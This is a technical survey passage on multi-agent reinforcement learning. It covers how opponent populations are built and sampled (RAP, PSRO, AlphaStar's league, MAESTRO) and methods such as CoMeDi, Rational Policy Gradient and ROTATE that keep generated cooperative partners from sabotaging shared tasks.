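A learner that trains against one new opponent after another can forget how to beat the earlier ones. Most methods therefore store opponents and reuse them in training, as the hall of fame does in evolutionary search. Stored opponents also don't change, so a win rate or regret measured against one stays usable for longer. A population can represent a random mixture of opponents, which a single policy usually can't.

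A designer who trains an agent against a population of opponents must separately choose which opponents to keep and how often to train against each. Two methods with the same twenty opponents can produce very different learners if one samples them evenly and the other almost always picks the most difficult.

### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky and colleagues responded to the failures of a single adversary with RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), which trains $n$ adversaries alongside the learner. Every episode draws one of them at random with equal probability. If $\theta$ stands for the learner's weights and $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$, the objective is

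$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} V(\pi_\theta, \sigma_{\phi_i})$$

The learner updates on all the episodes, and each adversary only on those it took part in.

The adversaries differ because they start from different random weights and learn from different random episodes. The objective doesn't reward them for being different. Vinitsky and colleagues expect the randomness to be enough to keep them different, because a learner that adapts too closely to one adversary becomes vulnerable in another way that a different adversary can exploit. If the learner had only one weakness, they would expect all the adversaries to converge on it.

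The earlier example of the robot in the wind shows how adversaries' starting points can matter. Let the wind $w$ take any value from −1 to +1, and let every policy improve in small steps. While the learner's sideways force $x$ is close to 0, an adversary at −1 stays there, because weakening its wind would at first do less damage. Two adversaries that start on opposite sides therefore stay on those sides, and the learner settles at the maximin choice, $x = 0$. (If the adversaries computed exact best responses instead, both would jump to the same side as soon as $x$ moved away from 0.) With two adversaries at +1 and one at −1, the learner settles at $x = -1/3$. Its return when $w = -1$ is then −1.78, although $x = 0$ would have guaranteed at least −1. This happens because RAP averages over its adversaries, which gives little weight to a threat that few of them pose.

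Learners trained with three adversaries did well against adversaries from other runs, unlike learners trained with one. But the adversaries might simply have been weaker, since they shared a fixed total amount of training. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore also point to their tests with altered physics. Each cell below gives two average returns, the first with mass and friction changed for the whole robot and the second with friction varied across body parts.

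| | hopper | half-cheetah | ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 1182 / 472 | 5659 / 5592 | 6336 / 2908 |
| one adversary | 1094 / 913 | 5593 / 5664 | 6349 / 3206 |
| three adversaries | 2039 / 1598 | 5912 / 6046 | 6432 / 3272 |
| five adversaries | 2021 / 1565 | 6323 / 6406 | 6438 / 3203 |
| random mass and friction | 2662 / 1636 | 3864 / 3656 | 6743 / 3613 |

Training against a population of opponents helped the hopper a great deal, the half-cheetah somewhat and the ant hardly at all. Randomising mass and friction directly, over the same ranges as in the first test, worked better than the population for the hopper and the ant. It failed on the half-cheetah, apparently because the learner concentrated on slippery floors at the expense of others, but changing the friction range fixed the problem. RAP's main advantage is therefore that nobody has to choose those ranges.

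Vinitsky and colleagues don't know why the population helps. It may approximate a random mixture of adversaries, or it may raise the chance that at least one is strong. They suggest giving a single adversary a random input so that it could vary its attack between episodes. If this worked as well as a population, the population would be unnecessary.

### Policy-space response oracles

RAP's adversaries keep changing along with the learner, so the population doesn't preserve their earlier versions. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) instead freeze every policy. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), records the stored policies' results against each other in a payoff table. It then computes an equilibrium of the table, a mixture that no stored policy can beat on average, and trains a new best response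 to that mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from a population that contains only rock, PSRO runs as follows:

1. The table has one entry, 0 for rock against rock. The only possible mixture is pure rock, and the best response is paper.
2. The table now covers rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is pure paper, and the best response is scissors.
3. The table covers all three moves, and the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. No response earns more than 0, so the algorithm stops.

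In a larger game, finding a best response means training a new neural network against opponents drawn from the mixture, and the table's entries are averages over simulated games. The final agent plays the mixture by drawing one policy at the start of each game and using it throughout. The individual policies may be weak. For example, the scissors policy above trained only against paper and loses every game to rock.

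Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods differ from PSRO only in how they weight the stored opponents. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives iterated best response, which cycles. Weighting them equally gives fictitious play, which can waste rounds by finding a strategy that is already in the population. For example, against an even mixture of rock and paper, paper earns 0.5 on average and scissors earns 0, so the best response is paper again.

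Equilibrium weights avoid that repetition, but they can exclude opponents that still matter. Once paper joins rock in the population, rock gets no weight, so the next policy never trains against it. In sequential games, a policy trained against equilibrium opponents also gets no practice in situations those opponents never reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a small minimum probability.

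PSRO also requires a lot of computation. Each round involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and with $K$ policies for each of $n$ players the table has $K^n$ entries, or 10,000 for ten policies and four players. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (both 2026) propose variants meant to reduce the amount of play required.

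### Weighting towards opponents that win

AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a population called the league. Besides past versions of the main agent, the league contained exploiters, which trained specifically to beat the main agent. An exploiter doesn't need to play well against other opponents, because it is useful if it finds a weakness that the main agent can then train to remove.

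AlphaStar had no equilibrium to compute when it chose opponents. Its rule, prioritised fictitious self-play, needs only the learner's win rates. Samvelyan and colleagues, who used it as a comparison for MAESTRO, write the probability that learner $A$ meets stored opponent $B$ as

$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. With $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, opponents that usually beat the learner come up most often, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The choice of $f$ has a large effect even with three opponents:

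| weight $f(x)$ | opponent the learner beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $1-x$ | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The last row is skill-matched sampling, which weights opponents by the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues used for levels. It gives little time to opponents the learner can't beat, whereas $(1-x)^p$ gives them the most, as maximin return would.

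Both rules also give zero weight to an opponent that the learner has always beaten. If the learner happens to win its first few games against an opponent, it never faces that opponent again and may later lose the ability to beat it. Samvelyan and colleagues added a small constant to every probability to prevent this.

### Choosing the opponent and the environment together

MAESTRO selects opponents and environments in pairs, since an opponent that attacks head-on is most dangerous in an open arena, and a defensive one in winding corridors. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with made-up regrets for three opponents and four environments:

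| | environment 1 | environment 2 | environment 3 | environment 4 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **opponent C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **average** | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A generator that picked the opponent and the environment separately, each by its average regret, would choose opponent C and environment 3, where the regret is 0.4. It would miss the highest regret, 0.6, which occurs with opponent A in environment 1, because their averages are the lowest or tied for lowest. Choosing by averages also missed the highest-regret pair when the researchers estimated a trained learner's regret on 16 random environments against every stored opponent.

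MAESTRO keeps a list of environments for each of its $N$ stored opponents. It usually picks the opponent whose list contains the environment with the highest regret, but every opponent has at least a $\lambda/N$ chance of being picked. With ten opponents and $\lambda = 0.1$, it picks the top one 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. In half of the episodes, on average, the learner then plays in an environment from the chosen opponent's list and updates its policy. In the rest, it plays in a new random environment only to measure regret, without updating its policy.

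Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in LaserTag, where two agents hunt each other through a grid with light beams, and in a two-car racing game. The agents trained only on random levels, then were tested on 13 human-designed LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks against opponents from six other training methods. Each of these methods combined either random or high-regret environments with opponents chosen by self-play, fictitious self-play or AlphaStar's rule. MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results in both games, although the self-play methods led early in LaserTag. When MAESTRO chose opponents uniformly or by AlphaStar's rule, with everything else unchanged, its agents learned more slowly and were less robust.

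In another test, MAESTRO's agents faced specialists that had trained only on the test map, for the same number of updates. MAESTRO's agents had never seen these maps, but they won on average across four LaserTag levels and three racing tracks. The specialists had never faced MAESTRO's agents, so their losses suggest that training on one map left them vulnerable to unfamiliar opponents even on that map. The specialists did not train against the finished MAESTRO agents, which would have made the test harder.

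All these experiments used estimates of the learner's regret, from maximum Monte Carlo in LaserTag and positive value loss in the racing game. Both methods estimate regret poorly in other settings, so selecting pairs seems to help even when the estimates are rough.

### Current policy or old checkpoints

Not every experiment favours training against a population. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) trained agents to play a four-player card game won by the first player to get rid of all their cards. Each agent trained against copies of its current policy, a pool that included up to 20 saved checkpoints, or a hand-written program called Smart. The agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy moves in each update. The table shows how often each trained agent won against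 three copies of each test opponent, where 25% would be an even result.

| trained against | random player | greedy program | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| pool with checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The current policy was the best opponent to train against in every column, even for beating Smart. Patwa attributes this to the current policy always matching the learner's skill, while old checkpoints take up training time with mistakes the learner no longer makes. Smart steers every game into the same narrow range of situations.

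Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that self-play provided more training data. In self-play, the learner controls all four seats and learns from every decision. In the other two conditions, it learns only from the seats it controls, which is one in four against Smart. Self-play therefore produced up to four times as much data from the same number of games. The differences between self-play and checkpoints are also small. Each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 test games, and sampling error in those games alone could explain any one of the three gaps. However, the gaps were larger with another learning algorithm and in the same direction. Patwa notes that checkpoints may do better over a longer training run.

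A much larger comparison also found no advantage in keeping a population. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,000 training runs in five two-player zero-sum games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have millions of distinct situations but are small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly. PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play did not outperform PPO and similar methods trained with plain self-play.

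This is surprising, because plain self-play cycles in games like rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues attribute the difference to three features that successful self-play methods share, which are easiest to see in an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. It chooses each new policy by

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left( \sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a) \;-\; \frac{D(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}})}{\eta} \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi, \rho) \right)$$

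Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, $D$ measures how far apart two policies are, and $\rho$ is a reference policy, for example one that picks actions at random. The numbers $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the last two terms. The first term makes the learner exploit its opponent, the second keeps each update small, and the third pulls the policy back towards $\rho$. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that has been playing too much rock still shifts towards paper, but the pull towards random play makes each swing smaller than the last, and the policy settles on playing all three moves equally often.

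PPO can do the same if it has a large enough bonus for randomness. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies used too small a bonus, since single-agent problems need less. Consistent with this, Patwa found that adding a moderate bonus raised PPO's win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, a larger gain than any from choosing between checkpoints and the current policy. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a self-play method called VRPO had over 15% lower exploitability than several policy-gradient methods in mid-sized games.

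A population is therefore not the only way to stop cycling in two-player zero-sum games, and it may be wasteful. These experiments don't cover cooperative games or robots that must withstand changes in physics.

### Deciding which opponents to store

PSRO adds each best response it trains to the population, whether or not it is useful. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a population by its population exploitability. This is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of the stored policies, measured against every possible opponent, not just the stored ones.

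They proved that for any rule that computes weights only from the payoff table, and for any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which PSRO with this rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to store all $N$ strategies. The table contains no information about strategies outside the population, so PSRO can keep adding responses that contribute almost nothing. In some of these games, the equilibrium mixes only $S$ strategies, and a rule with access to the full game would finish within $S + 2$ rounds.

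Nobody has the full game's payoffs in practice. Global PSRO, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates the missing information by further training:

1. It forms several mixtures of the stored policies, one by an ordinary rule such as equilibrium weights and the rest at random.
2. It trains a response to each mixture. One network produces all the responses, with the mixture as an extra input, to save computation.
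3. For each response, it estimates what the population exploitability would be if that response joined.
4. It stores the response that gives the lowest estimate, along with the strongest opponent it found while making that estimate.

The researchers compared this with several weighting rules in Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. All the methods trained for the same total number of steps. The table gives estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs, where lower is better.

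| | 19 million steps | 77 million steps | 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium weights | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| PSRO, mixture hardest to exploit from outside | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Equal and equilibrium weights performed about the same. Projected replicator dynamics, a rule that Lanctot and colleagues designed to keep some weight on every opponent, was clearly worse. Choosing which trained responses to store made far more difference than any of the weightings, and in smaller games much of the benefit disappeared when the algorithm picked among them at random. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, ordinary equilibrium weights did slightly better than Global PSRO. The experiments compared Global PSRO only with other population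 methods, so it remains unclear whether it would beat well-tuned self-play.

In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2025) keep a varied population of opponents because their learners, which try to recognise an opponent from its behaviour and adapt, need practice with many kinds. Six opponents train at a time, each to earn a high return and to behave so distinctively that a second network can tell from a record of play which of the six produced it. After 25 rounds, the method ranks the resulting 150 policies by how well each does against its own best response and keeps every fifth one, so the final 30 range from weak to strong.

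Jing and colleagues tested five kinds of learner in a chasing game, a food-gathering game and Overcooked. The test opponents switched policy every ten episodes and included three groups of unseen policies, graded by strength. Learners trained with the 30 varied opponents generally did better against unseen ones than those trained with 30 hand-written programs or with opponents from 30 self-play runs. Dropping either objective generally made the results worse. Larger sets of opponents tended to help, although in the chasing game some kinds of learner got worse as the set grew.

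This generator doesn't use the learner's performance, so it isn't adversarial in the sense of the other methods here. Its success suggests that training against a broad range of opponents can provide some of the robustness that other methods are designed to achieve by targeting weaknesses. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their stored opponents never change during play, which leaves the learner unprepared for opponents that learn.

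### Low exploitability inside and outside a population

PSRO's equilibrium mixture does not lose on average to any policy stored in its table, or to any mixture of them. It also does not lose on average to an outside opponent whose results against the stored policies match a weighted average of the stored opponents' results, but it has no guarantee against other outside opponents.

In an extreme case, agents play 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, and the population contains three policies: always rock, always paper and always scissors. The equilibrium draws one policy for each match, each with probability one third, and no policy in the population can beat it on average. But an opponent that always plays the move that beats the learner's previous one breaks even on average in the first round and wins the other 999.

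PSRO next searches for such an opponent. If every search finds an exact best response, the mixture's true exploitability eventually falls to zero. With neural networks, a search may fail because no weakness exists or because training was too short to find it.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the gap can be. Its algorithm, CSRO, keeps PSRO's loop but has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each best response as a program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current mixture or a description of them. In some versions, the model then revises its program based on the program's score, or an evolutionary system called AlphaEvolve improves it.

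The researchers tested the final mixtures in 1,000-round matches against 43 programs from rock-paper-scissors competitions. Scores are rounds won minus rounds lost.

| | average over the 43 programs | against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | −423 |
| CSRO, one attempt, no information about opponents | 135 | −614 |
| CSRO, one attempt, opponents described | 130 | −67 |
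| CSRO, repeated revision, opponents' code shown | 160 | −38 |
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 51 | −25 |
| contextual regret minimisation | 165 | −16 |

A player who picks every move at random would score about 0 against all 43 competition programs. Neural PSRO did far worse, even though its equilibrium mixture was by construction safe against the opponents in its own population. Evidently, that population never included opponents that track and predict moves as the competition programs do.

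Describing the stored opponents to the language model hardly changed its average score, but reduced its worst loss from 614 to 67. So the population made it more robust, while its general skill seems to have come from the model itself. Some of that skill may be prior knowledge. The competitions took place around 2000, and Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the training data probably covered strategies for the game. This makes the 43 programs a less reliable test for CSRO than for PSRO. Contextual regret minimisation, which used self-play and no language model, did at least as well on both measures.

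Equilibrium weights were also a problem in CSRO, because the equilibrium often put nearly all its probability on the newest program. A prompt restricted to opponents with substantial weight might therefore describe only one. Including the five highest-weighted programs generally worked better.

Low exploitability against all possible opponents is a much stronger property, but it only means the agent doesn't lose on average. Hennes and colleagues also ran 100-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. A near-optimal strategy computed by a classical algorithm had no losing match-up, and it won 62 chips per match from a player who always calls. CSRO with AlphaEvolve won 110 from the same player by adapting to its habits, but lost about 4 to the near-optimal strategy.

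Even this protection depends on the game having two players with opposed interests. With more players, or with shared interests, a game can have several equilibria whose strategies are incompatible with one another, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that a response to one equilibrium may overfit to it. Even a cooperative partner can then ruin the score by following a different convention.

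## Preventing generated partners from sabotaging cooperative tasks

A generator that is rewarded when the learner fails will usually produce partners that sabotage the task, because nothing else lowers the shared score as far. The learner can't recover the score with such a partner and learns nothing from it. It can adapt to a partner that follows an unfamiliar convention, even though the score drops at first.

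### A partner that ruins the game

Suppose the learner and a partner are carrying a table and must leave a room together. Each picks the left or the right door, and the partner can also drop the table. Both receive the return shown. The game has the same structure as an example in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025).

| | partner goes left | partner goes right | partner drops the table |
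|---|---|---|---|
| **learner goes left** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **learner goes right** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to minimise the learner's return always drops the table. The learner then gets −1 whatever policy it follows.

This partner causes no regret, because even a best response does no better with it than the learner does. If the learner goes left, a partner that goes right causes a regret of 1, so a generator that maximises regret will choose that partner instead. The learner can then improve by going right more often.

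Maximising regret can still produce partners that are bad at the game. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one partner action earns 5 points whatever the learner does, and another earns 1 point or none, depending on what the learner does. Only the second action can cause regret, so a regret-maximising partner plays it, even though every possible learner would earn more from the first.

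### Secret handshakes

A more serious problem arises when the partner can observe the learner before acting. Suppose the learner first shows a red or a blue card, which earns nothing, and the partner goes right after red but drops the table after blue. The best response is to show red and go right, which earns 1. A learner that shows blue and goes left gets −1, so its regret is 2. With an honest partner that always goes right, the same learner's regret is 1. A generator that maximises regret therefore prefers the partner that drops the table.

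Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term "handshake" for an opening move that tests whether an agent is playing with its usual teammate. In their Overcooked example, one cook starts the game by putting a plate in an odd place. Its usual teammate picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook treats its partner as a stranger and stops cooperating.

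A handshake takes one or two moves out of a long episode, so it hardly lowers the score of the team that uses it. Learning the handshake doesn't help the learner much either, because if it learns to show red, the next partner can demand blue. If a partner demands a particular sequence of ten red and blue cards, a learner that picks colors at random will get it right about once in 1,000 games.

### Adversarial diversity and CoMeDi

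Handshakes first became a problem in work on generating varied partners. Adversarial diversity trains $m$ policies $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$ to do well with themselves and badly with each other:

$$\max \sum_{i} \left( V(\sigma_i, \sigma_i) - \frac{\lambda}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} V(\sigma_i, \sigma_j) \right)$$

This resembles regret, but the gap is between generated policies, and the learner trains with them only afterwards. The reasoning is that two competent policies that fail together must be following incompatible conventions. Earlier methods instead rewarded policies for choosing different actions. Two cooks who take different routes around a counter count as different by that measure, although they may work together perfectly.

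A policy can also score badly with others by using a handshake to identify strangers and then sabotaging them. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, which studies a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards except their own. Policies had learned to play useless cards on purpose, which ends the game early. To prevent this, the researchers changed the hidden cards in each cross-play game so that they still fit what the agent had observed, but the game could have come from self-play. The agent then can't tell which kind of game it is in. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this method needs hidden information, which Overcooked lacks because both players see everything.

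Their own method, CoMeDi, works without hidden information. It trains one policy at a time. The new policy $\sigma_n$ minimises

$$-V(\sigma_n, \sigma_n) + \alpha V(\sigma_n, \sigma^*) - \beta V_{\text{mix}}(\sigma_n, \sigma^*)$$

where $\sigma^*$ is the stored policy it currently works best with. The first two terms are adversarial diversity again. The last is the return in mixed-play, which goes as follows:

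1. The algorithm picks a random time step.
2. Before that step, each player's actions come at random from $\sigma_n$ or $\sigma^*$.
3. From that step on, $\sigma_n$ controls both players, and only this part of the game counts for training.

A handshake can now fail in a game where the new policy earns reward for success, so the policy can lose reward if it sabotages the game after the handshake fails.

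Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a short game called Balance Beam. Two players on a line of five positions each move twice, at the same time. They score a point each time they land on the same position, so the maximum score is 2. A player that steps off the line ends the game with a penalty, which makes sabotage easy. The first policy, trained by ordinary self-play, mostly broke ties by moving right. The table describes the second policy for different values of $\beta$. The last column gives its score with a hand-written partner that breaks ties by moving left, the opposite of the first policy's usual choice.

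| $\beta$ | self-play | cross-play with first policy | cross-play games with a step off the line | with left-moving partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

Without mixed-play, the second policy has the lowest cross-play score and so looks the most different from the first, but part of that difference is sabotage. Too much mixed-play makes the second policy start to copy the first, and it copied the first policy's play exactly in 24% of games.

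In a study with 25 people, CoMeDi's agent averaged 3.68 in Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout. An agent trained the same way but without mixed-play averaged 2.48, and a self-play agent averaged 2.08. Another eight people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. The CoMeDi agent had no memory, and one user noticed that it sometimes broke a rhythm they had established.

Mixed-play works only if repeating a handshake carries a penalty. If players can signal freely at every step, a policy can repeat the handshake after the switch to self-play and keep sabotaging anyone who doesn't know it. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals from the game or penalizing their use.

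Lauffer and colleagues make the more basic objection that sabotage doesn't require a handshake. Suppose the door game has no cards and the partner can also block the right-hand door. Blocking earns 0.9 if the learner goes left and −1 if it goes right, so the partner always does worse by blocking than by going left. Suppose also that one stored team always goes right and a new team goes left. If the new team's partner blocks the right-hand door instead, the new team loses 0.1 in self-play, but its partner's score with the stored team's learner drops from 0 to −1. Adversarial diversity rewards this choice unless cross-play has very little weight. Mixed-play can't prevent the sabotage, because the game ends after one move.

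### Partners that are a best response to someone

Lauffer and colleagues restrict which policies a partner may have, instead of hiding from the partner whom it is playing with. A partner $\sigma$ can pursue any adversarial objective as long as $\sigma$ is a best response to at least one policy $\pi'$. They call such a partner rational.

In the door game, going left and going right are both rational for a partner, because each is a best response to a learner that does the same. Dropping the table and blocking the door are not best responses to anything the learner could do, so the restriction to rational partners excludes them. If the learner goes left, the most damaging partner still allowed goes right. In the only equilibrium, the learner chooses each door half the time and earns 0.5 on average with any rational partner. The restriction has no effect in a zero-sum game, because an opponent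 that minimises the learner's return is already playing a best response to the learner.

The condition is hard to enforce directly, since $\pi'$ could be any policy. Rational Policy Gradient therefore trains a helper, the manipulator, to play the part of $\pi'$. The partner learns only to earn a high return with the manipulator. The manipulator is the one with the adversarial objective, and it can influence the partner only through how it plays with it. Each update has four steps:

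1. A copy of the partner takes one or more ordinary learning steps while playing with the manipulator.
2. The updated copy plays with the learner.
3. The algorithm calculates how a small change to the manipulator would have changed what the copy learned, and through that the learner's return. It then changes the manipulator in the direction that lowers this return.
4. The real partner takes one ordinary learning step with the updated manipulator.

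Step 3 requires differentiating through the learning in step 1. Let $\theta$ be the partner's weights, $\phi$ the manipulator's weights, $U$ their return together and $O$ the adversarial objective. For a single learning step of size $a$,

$$\theta' = \theta + a \nabla_\theta U(\theta, \phi), \qquad \nabla_\phi O(\theta') = a \left[ \nabla_\phi \nabla_\theta U(\theta, \phi) \right] \nabla_{\theta'} O(\theta')$$

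The term in square brackets measures how the manipulator's weights affect the direction in which the partner learns. In the door game, if the learner goes left, the manipulator learns to go right, because this teaches the partner to go right too. The manipulator cannot make dropping the table rewarding for the partner, so the partner never learns to do it.

The partner also does a small share of its training, typically 5% to 20%, with the agents it will later face. Otherwise the manipulator could make the partner fail by keeping it away from the situations those agents create. If the share is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

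The restriction works with several existing methods. Lauffer and colleagues first added it to adversarial diversity, with two policies, in Overcooked's Cramped Room layout:

| | self-play | cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

CoMeDi's policies and those from ordinary adversarial diversity seem almost completely incompatible. Videos show that this is because, when paired with a stranger, they stand in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody can finish a dish. The new method's policies cooperate perfectly with each other, so they show no sabotage but also no useful variety. Lauffer and colleagues argue that this small kitchen allows very little variety.

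The method can find incompatible conventions where they exist. In STORM, two players collect red and green coins and score when they meet with matching colours. One policy learned to collect red and the other green. When paired, they started with different colours, then switched to get a partial reward. A modified version of the game added a corner that took points from both players whenever either stood in it. CoMeDi's policies used the corner to sabotage unfamiliar partners, while the new method's policies avoided it.

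Sabotage in the population does not always make the learner a bad partner. In the study by Sarkar and colleagues, CoMeDi's agent scored higher with people than every other agent in the same Cramped Room layout. It had learned partly by imitating recordings of each policy playing with itself, with no other policy to sabotage. In such a population, sabotage mainly wastes places on similar policies by making them look different. It does more harm when the learner has to play with the policies that sabotage their partners.

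### Attacks by rational partners

Lauffer and colleagues also used their method to look for weaknesses in frozen agents. In the Cramped Room, a self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with a rational partner trained against it. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise, but the partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

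A larger set of attacks used a version of the coin game in which players can't see each other. Each agent faced three newly trained partners: one that minimised the agent's return without restriction, a rational one that minimised its return, and a rational one that maximised its regret.

| how the agent trained | score in training | unrestricted, lowest return | rational, lowest return | rational, largest regret |
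|---|---|---|---|---|
| self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| adversarial diversity | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| the same, rational partners | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| return-minimising partner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| the same, rational partner | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| regret-maximising partner (PAIRED) | 0.13 | 0.0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| the same, rational partner | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

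The unrestricted partners sabotaged the task by not collecting coins, so the scores against them can't be used to judge the agents. The rational return-minimisers were weak attackers, because they barely affected the self-play agent, while the regret attack cut its score to 0.16. A score of 0.96 against the return-minimisers is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

The regret attack is more informative. Against it, the agent trained for diversity scored 0.25, little better than self-play, while the agents trained against a rational adversary scored 0.72 and 0.84. The agent that scored 0.84 had trained against the same kind of regret-maximiser that attacked it, which probably helped. Removing sabotage made adversarial training useful in this game, but training for diversity alone gave little protection.

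The method requires a lot of computation. Adding manipulators made adversarial diversity about three times slower, and the gradient estimates in step 3 are noisy, so they require large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that training converges to rational partners.

### Regret measured from every state

ROTATE keeps partners cooperative by changing their objective. It generates partners one at a time against the current learner $\pi$. Let $\pi_\sigma$ be a best response to partner $\sigma$. The cooperative regret is $V(\pi_\sigma, \sigma) - V(\pi, \sigma)$, and Wang and colleagues first add a competence bonus, which is $\lambda$ times the return that the partner reaches with its best response. The partner then maximises

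$$(1 + \lambda) V(\pi_\sigma, \sigma) - V(\pi, \sigma)$$

The bonus guarantees a minimum of competence. Let $V_{\text{best}}$ be the highest return any team can reach and $V_{\text{worst}}$ the lowest return any partner can inflict on the learner. A partner that can reach $V_{\text{best}}$ scores at least $\lambda V_{\text{best}}$ on this objective, because regret is never negative. The partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much, and its return with the learner is at least $V_{\text{worst}}$. Rearranging gives

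$$V(\pi_\sigma, \sigma) \geq \frac{\lambda V_{\text{best}} + V_{\text{worst}}}{\lambda + 1}$$

In the door game, where these values are 1 and −1, $\lambda = 3$ guarantees that somebody can earn at least 0.5 with the partner.

This bound does not prevent handshakes. The partner that reads the learner's card earns 1 with its best response and −1 with a learner that shows blue. No partner can do better on either term, so this partner maximises the objective for every $\lambda$.

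ROTATE therefore also measures regret from the middle of the game. It collects the states $X$ that the partner visits with the learner and the states $B$ that it visits with its best response. With $V_s$ for the return from state $s$ onwards, the full objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim X}\left[(1+\lambda_1) V_s(\pi_\sigma, \sigma) - V_s(\pi, \sigma)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}\left[(1+\lambda_2) V_s(\pi_\sigma, \sigma) - V_s(\pi, \sigma)\right]$$

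Suppose the learner in the door game shows blue and goes left, and scores are averaged over the states before and after the card. The partner that drops the table after blue scores $2.5 + \lambda_2$, and the honest partner that always goes right scores $2 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, so the honest partner scores higher once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.5. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes the partner that drops the table because even a best response can get only −1 with it after a blue card.

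A second bound covers these mid-game states. With $\Lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, the return available to a best response, averaged over the states in training, is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda V'_{\text{best}} + 2 V'_{\text{worst}}}{\Lambda + 2}$$

where the two values are now also averages over visited states. With both weights at 4, this is four-fifths of the way from worst to best. Because the bound concerns an average, it still allows sabotage in rare states. Both bounds also assume that the partner maximises its objective exactly, which a neural network may not do.

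Training repeats the following steps for 20 or 30 rounds:

1. The learner's policy stays frozen while a new partner and a new best response start from random weights.
2. The partner plays full games with each of them. It also plays games that start from a state reached with the learner and continue with the best response, and the reverse.
3. The best response updates to raise its return. The partner updates to raise its return with the best response and lower its return with the learner.
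4. The finished partner joins a buffer of all earlier partners.
5. The learner trains with partners drawn from the buffer with equal probability. It remembers what has happened in the episode, so it can work out what kind of partner it has.

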